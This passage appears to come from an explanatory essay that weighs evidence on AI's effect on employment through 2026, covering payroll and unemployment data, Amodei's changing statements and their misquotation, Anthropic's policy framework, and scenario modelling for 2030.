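The best-known evidence of an early effect is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which tracks employment by age and by the occupation's exposure to AI, using data from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States. In the first version, from August 2025, employment of workers aged 22–25 in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to that of other workers, after controlling for shocks to their employers. The decline was 16% in the November 2025 version.

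The August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), compares the employment of young workers in exposed occupations with what it would have been had it kept pace with that of young workers in less exposed ones. On the update's new measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026. The three published figures do not form a single trend, because the method changed.

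The 19% figure measures how far young people's employment in exposed occupations fell behind their employment in less exposed ones, not the share who lost their jobs. After November 2022, young people's employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones, which left the first group 19% behind (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Roughly half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Most of the adjustment came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than from people leaving or losing jobs. AI so far seems to hurt newcomers more than existing workers, unlike the telephone company's automation, which hurt existing operators more.

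Several details suggest that AI is a cause. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to automate tasks, and was flat or rising where they use it to complement workers. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The losses were in work that relies on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, and young workers have more of that knowledge than practical experience. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account for remote work and interest rates.

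They still do not claim to have measured AI's effect. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before people used generative AI widely. The gap is also larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for changes in each firm's overall hiring depend heavily on the choice of method. The Roosevelt Institute's *The AI Job-Pocalypse Hasn’t Happened* (2026) points to a slowdown in teenage hiring even in sectors that AI has barely affected. A weak market for all young people can't by itself explain why those in exposed occupations did worse than their peers, but it could if those occupations are more sensitive to a general slowdown.

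### Unemployment up to November 2026

A hiring gap of this size could be hard to see in national figures. Employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and June 2026, according to GPA's *Researchers find no notable AI-related rise in unemployment*. In the Census supplement, 95.7% of all firms said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, while 2.3% said it had increased it and 2.0% said it had reduced it.

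Massenkoff and McCrory looked for an effect on unemployment in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official rate. They measured how the unemployment gap between the most exposed quarter of workers and the unexposed group had changed since ChatGPT's release, and the change was too small to distinguish from zero. They did find that workers aged 22–25 were 14% less likely than in 2022 to start a new job in an exposed occupation, though this result was barely statistically significant. Some of those not hired may have stayed in their old jobs, taken other work or returned to school.

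The method could detect a rise of about one percentage point in the exposed group's unemployment. It could miss a smaller rise, which could add up to about a quarter of a point to the national rate, because the group is a quarter of workers. It would detect a white-collar version of the Great Recession, which would double the group's unemployment from 3% to 6%. The study therefore provides good evidence against a large rise in unemployment by early 2026, but little evidence about a small one. It could also miss graduates who have never had a job, because the survey records no previous occupation for them.

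McCrory updated the analysis in July and again found that conditions for exposed workers had not worsened relative to other workers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that unemployment was 4.2% in June and that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. McCrory did not expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, but he did see weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs.

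Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that unemployment had fallen to 4.0% by November 2026. The rate fell because the labor force shrank by about 178,000, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected about 90,000 new ones. Over the year, the labor force had shrunk by a million. The economist Heather Long described the market as "low hire, low fire", which is bad for people looking for a first job. People who give up looking do not count as unemployed, so the rate could stay low even if AI were pushing some of them out of the labor force. Retirement and lower immigration can also shrink the labor force, and the monthly figures do not separate these causes.

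All of this evidence is about whether AI has begun to displace workers. Amodei wrote in January that it probably had not, so low unemployment in 2026 does not contradict his forecast. The hiring gap among 22-to-25-year-olds does not confirm it either, because it falls far short of the loss of half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. The figures also reflect AI that still needs people for part of almost every job, so they cannot show what employers would do with AI that didn't need them. Any estimate of that has to start from an assumption about AI's capabilities. Anthropic's own economic model, for example, relies on predictions that readers enter.

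Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to reduce employment at their firms by an average of 0.7% over three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. Both effects are much smaller than the one Amodei forecasts, but the two groups may not have had in mind AI as capable as he describes.

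## How the argument has been restated, quoted and disputed

Amodei's wording changed, but his argument changed much less than headlines suggested. Reporters described him as retreating from the argument in May 2026 and returning to it in June.

### The 90% example in January and May

In May, at an Anthropic briefing on financial services, Amodei sat beside JPMorgan Chase chief executive Jamie Dimon and said that if AI automates 90% of a job, the remaining 10% "kind of expands to be 100% of what people do" and they become about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg called this a very different framework from Amodei's earlier warnings, under a headline that described Amodei as "changing the narrative".

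In January, Amodei had used the same example, with the same numbers, to describe the second stage on the farm, which lasts only until machines do everything or almost everything. The remarks Lichtenberg quotes don't mention the third stage, so they sound more hopeful. But Amodei also warned at the briefing that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and could cause a "big disruption".

He also said, as he did in the January essay, that companies can choose between doing the same work with fewer resources and doing more with the same resources. In the essay, he added that the market would eventually produce both. Dimon was more confident that capitalism would create new jobs, though he acknowledged that life does not always get better for a town that loses a factory.

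One new element in May was Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about how much a system gains when only part of it gets faster. If machines do a share *p* of a job instantly, a worker's output rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *p*), which is 10 when *p* is 90% and 100 when it is 99%. At 100%, the formula divides by zero, and the job no longer needs a worker.

Output per worker therefore keeps rising until just before the last human task disappears. A firm whose employees become ten times as productive could be in a long second stage or near the end of a short one, and no one can tell which from the productivity figure alone. Amdahl's law explains why the last 10% is so valuable while people still do it. Whether they keep doing it depends on whether Amodei is right that developers will train away AI's remaining weaknesses, a claim he did not withdraw in May.

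### Lasting job loss and Anthropic's policy framework

In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that there was "a decent possibility" of significant, enduring job loss despite everyone's efforts. He added that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology", because of how broadly AI replicates human thinking. Lichtenberg later called this a re-escalation.

Amodei was more explicit about permanence in June than in January, but not more certain. In January, he bet "pretty strongly" against events going roughly as they had with earlier technologies, a bet he could win even if everyone found work after a terrible transition. In June, he described a "decent possibility" of lasting job loss, which is a less confident claim about a worse outcome. He also replaced "general labor substitute for humans" with the claim that AI "may" act as "a more general economic substitute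 for human cognitive abilities" than earlier technologies. The new wording leaves out physical work and claims only that AI is broader than what came before.

A note in the June essay makes the argument less clear. Amodei refers readers to his January essay for why Jevons' paradox and comparative advantage might be "overwhelmed by the pace of the technology". But in that essay he said that speed alone does not prevent an eventual recovery, and he based his case for lasting job loss on AI's breadth and its ability to fill its own gaps. Pace could still matter if AI learned each new job before many people had moved into it, but Amodei does not explain this in the short note.

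Amodei also wrote in June that AI would create new economic opportunities. His examples were individuals founding billion-dollar companies, and teams of a few people whose businesses already have hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Such companies may create a lot of wealth, but they are weak evidence that AI will create many jobs, because they are notable for employing so few people.

In an interview that month, Amodei distinguished more clearly between a painful transition and permanent job loss. According to 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*, he described some measures as help with "a bumpy but relatively usual transition". He then discussed longer-term economic support, which higher taxes on capital gains or AI companies could fund.

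Anthropic's policy framework, published with the June essay, makes general substitution conditional. If capabilities keep advancing, Anthropic writes, AI "may become a general substitute for human labor". The company plans for three levels of unemployment:

- At roughly 5%, it proposes training grants, easier occupational licensing, incentives to retain workers, and wage insurance, which partly compensates people who have to take a lower-paying job.
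- At 10%, its priority is expanded unemployment insurance, with extra help for the industries affected.
- At unprecedented levels, it expects governments to need lasting income support, perhaps through a basic income or public ownership of shares. It is less certain about the right policies here.

The summary of the framework contains a stronger claim. Anthropic writes that if AI compresses decades of scientific progress into years, "it's likely that AI will have acted as a general substitute for labor". This is still conditional, but it means that extraordinary growth would probably come with general substitution. Such growth could also happen without it, because AI could speed up research enormously while people still built the laboratories, ran the trials and cared for the patients.

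### Three scenarios for 2030

Three months later, *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) modeled what different assumptions about AI would mean for the US economy by the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute published the paper, and McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, co-wrote it. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their three scenarios and write that their views are not necessarily Anthropic's.

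The model's main inputs are how many of the economy's tasks AI can affect, how widely people use it for them, how much it raises productivity, how often it works without a person, and how many new human tasks appear. In the extreme scenario, AI can affect 50% of all tasks, and people use it for 60% of those, or 30% of the total. AI does 90% of that work alone, which is 27% of all tasks.

Only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ about 62% of workers, lose work to AI. Some displaced workers have to find jobs in other occupations, such as electrical work or construction, and unemployment rises because switching takes time.

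| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| New human tasks per 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP, compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
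| Labor's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Only the extreme scenario produces the 10–20% unemployment Amodei forecasts, and only that scenario produces the 10–20% annual growth he considers possible. If entry-level jobs are a tenth of all jobs, as assumed earlier, losing half of them, as he forecasts, would cut cognitive employment by about 8%. That is between the 3.9% fall in the substantial scenario and the 21.5% fall in the extreme one. Amodei could therefore be right about entry-level jobs even if unemployment stays below his forecast. The model does not distinguish junior workers from senior ones, so it cannot test the entry-level forecast directly.

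Much of the dispute about whether displaced workers will find new work concerns the assumptions in the row for new tasks. Korinek and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, then were about half as numerous until 2017. The modest scenario assumes that this later rate continues. The extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people, which is even less favorable to workers than Amodei's claim that AI will be good at the new jobs.

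Even the extreme scenario is not general substitution, because people keep the physical work and earn a third more for it. The average wage is 9.7% higher than it would be without AI, but about 8% fewer people have jobs, so workers' total income barely changes (1.097 × 0.92 ≈ 1.01), while capital income rises 81%. If robots could also do the physical work, workers would lose much of what keeps their total income steady.

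The model also leaves out the possibility that unemployed people spend less and so cause further layoffs. But according to Anthropic, some economists who reviewed a draft doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario understated what was already visible in the data.

Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, quotes Korinek as saying that the next year or two will show how quickly AI's capabilities and use are growing. Unemployment may be a poor early signal, because almost all of the difference between the three scenarios comes after 2027, so a low rate next year would fit all of them.

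### Misquotations and headlines

Amodei's entry-level forecast was about half of entry-level white-collar jobs, but people sometimes repeat it as a prediction that AI will eliminate "half of all tech jobs". That version wrongly includes senior programmers and omits junior staff in law, finance and consulting.

Restatements can also shift the forecast's dates. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, was still repeating the warning in late November, and a reader who counts five years from that article would arrive at late 2031. Amodei made the forecast in May 2025 and gave a range of one to five years, so it runs from May 2026 to May 2030. The earliest date has passed without half of these jobs disappearing, which rules out only the fastest version of the forecast.

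A third mistake is to treat the forecast as a description of the present. In July, Lichtenberg argued that if AI were replacing entry-level workers at the pace Amodei described, McCrory's unemployment data should already show it. The data are evidence against the view that large-scale replacement is under way, but Amodei had not claimed that it was.

That article has circulated under two headlines. According to one, Anthropic's head of economics explained why there has been no white-collar bloodbath "yet". According to the other, the company's CEO "was wrong". Lichtenberg's text supports the first. He writes that the fairer story "isn't that McCrory proved Amodei 'wrong' outright", and reports McCrory's view that the long-term future is uncertain.

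People also cite general substitution as something Anthropic has established, though neither Amodei nor the company has measured it. Amodei is partly responsible for this misreading, because his January sentence calling AI "a general labor substitute for humans" contains no "if" or "may". In context, the sentence is a prediction, since it restates his point about AI taking the new jobs. Anthropic's later documents state the condition in the same sentence as the claim.

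In November, Amodei's reported suggestion that immersive video games could placate people left jobless by AI spread without its date. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's CEO on AI job losses* (2026) presented it as something he had told the *Wall Street Journal*, and inferred that AI companies expect displacement sooner than they admit. But according to Thakker (2026), in *Amodei Video Games for AI Job Losses*, he reportedly floated the idea while he worked at OpenAI, which he left before co-founding Anthropic in 2021. The suggestion is therefore too old to show much about what he expects now.

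Two reports from December 7 differ on whether Amodei was making a prediction or a recommendation. In EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), he says that risks to employment may limit how fast the United States deploys AI. In the Chinese financial outlet 格隆汇's *Anthropic CEO：出于就业风险考虑，AI的部署可能需要放缓* (2026), he says that deployment may need to slow down because of those risks. In both, he opposes a pause by the US industry alone. Anthropic's June framework had already called on policymakers to consider the pace of deployment if AI becomes a general substitute for labor.

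### Expertise and motive

The computer scientist Yann LeCun rejected the argument in April 2026. He denied that AI differs in kind from earlier technological revolutions, and told people to listen to five economists he named. Economists know more than AI executives about how labor markets adjust, but they disagree about AI. Korinek and colleagues note that Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on GDP is slightly below their modest scenario. Estimates by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and by Martin Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, are close to the substantial scenario.

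Korinek also worked with Suh on models of artificial general intelligence, which he and his colleagues use as a benchmark for the extreme scenario. The same economist can therefore reach very different results by changing his assumptions about AI. Expertise in labor markets helps economists work out the effects of AI that can do most cognitive tasks, but it cannot establish whether developers will build such AI by 2030.

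Acemoglu has accused Amodei of motivated reasoning, though he also thinks Amodei is sincere. These judgments are compatible, because people can sincerely hold beliefs that their interests have influenced. Anthropic benefits if investors and customers think its products can do the work of many employees. But Amodei's warnings could also cost the company money, since he uses them to argue for taxes on AI companies and stricter regulation.

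In May, Lichtenberg suggested that Amodei had either changed his mind or found it useful to sound more optimistic while Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon. If self-interest can explain both alarming and reassuring statements, motive is a poor guide to whether either is true.

Motive matters most for claims that outsiders cannot check, such as what a company's unreleased models can do. It matters less for Amodei's four reasons, which anyone can compare with adoption surveys, employment data and the performance of public models. McCrory, who also works for Anthropic, reported that AI had not noticeably raised unemployment.

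In July 2026, the public statement "We Must Act Now" warned about the speed of AI and the displacement of workers, but it did not assert that AI would become a general substitute for labor. Someone who feared a painful transition could sign it and still expect displaced workers to find new jobs. Noah Smith, who had argued that comparative advantage could preserve well-paid work, refused to sign. Refusing to sign does not by itself show which of Amodei's claims a person rejects, since people can also object to a statement's wording or proposed remedies.

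### What the public expects

Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. They asked when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, how widely people would use it, how much time it would save, and how often it would work alone. The median respondent expected AI to reach that level on six of the eight tasks by 2030. When the researchers entered the typical answers into their model, it produced GDP about 10% higher than without AI and unemployment of around 5%, close to the substantial scenario.

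The median answers imply that AI will be able to affect 44% of the economy's tasks, close to the 50% in the extreme scenario. The results are much milder because respondents expected people to use AI for 40% of those tasks, compared with 60% in the extreme scenario, and AI to work alone about half the time, compared with 90%. They also expected it to save less time. A person can therefore agree with Amodei that AI will be able to do a very wide range of work and still expect only moderate unemployment.

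Many people do not expect AI to reach the Nobel-level ability in Amodei's definition of powerful AI. In the survey, 39% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, while 40% said it never would. *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) suggests that the public and Anthropic's staff disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about how such AI would affect employment.
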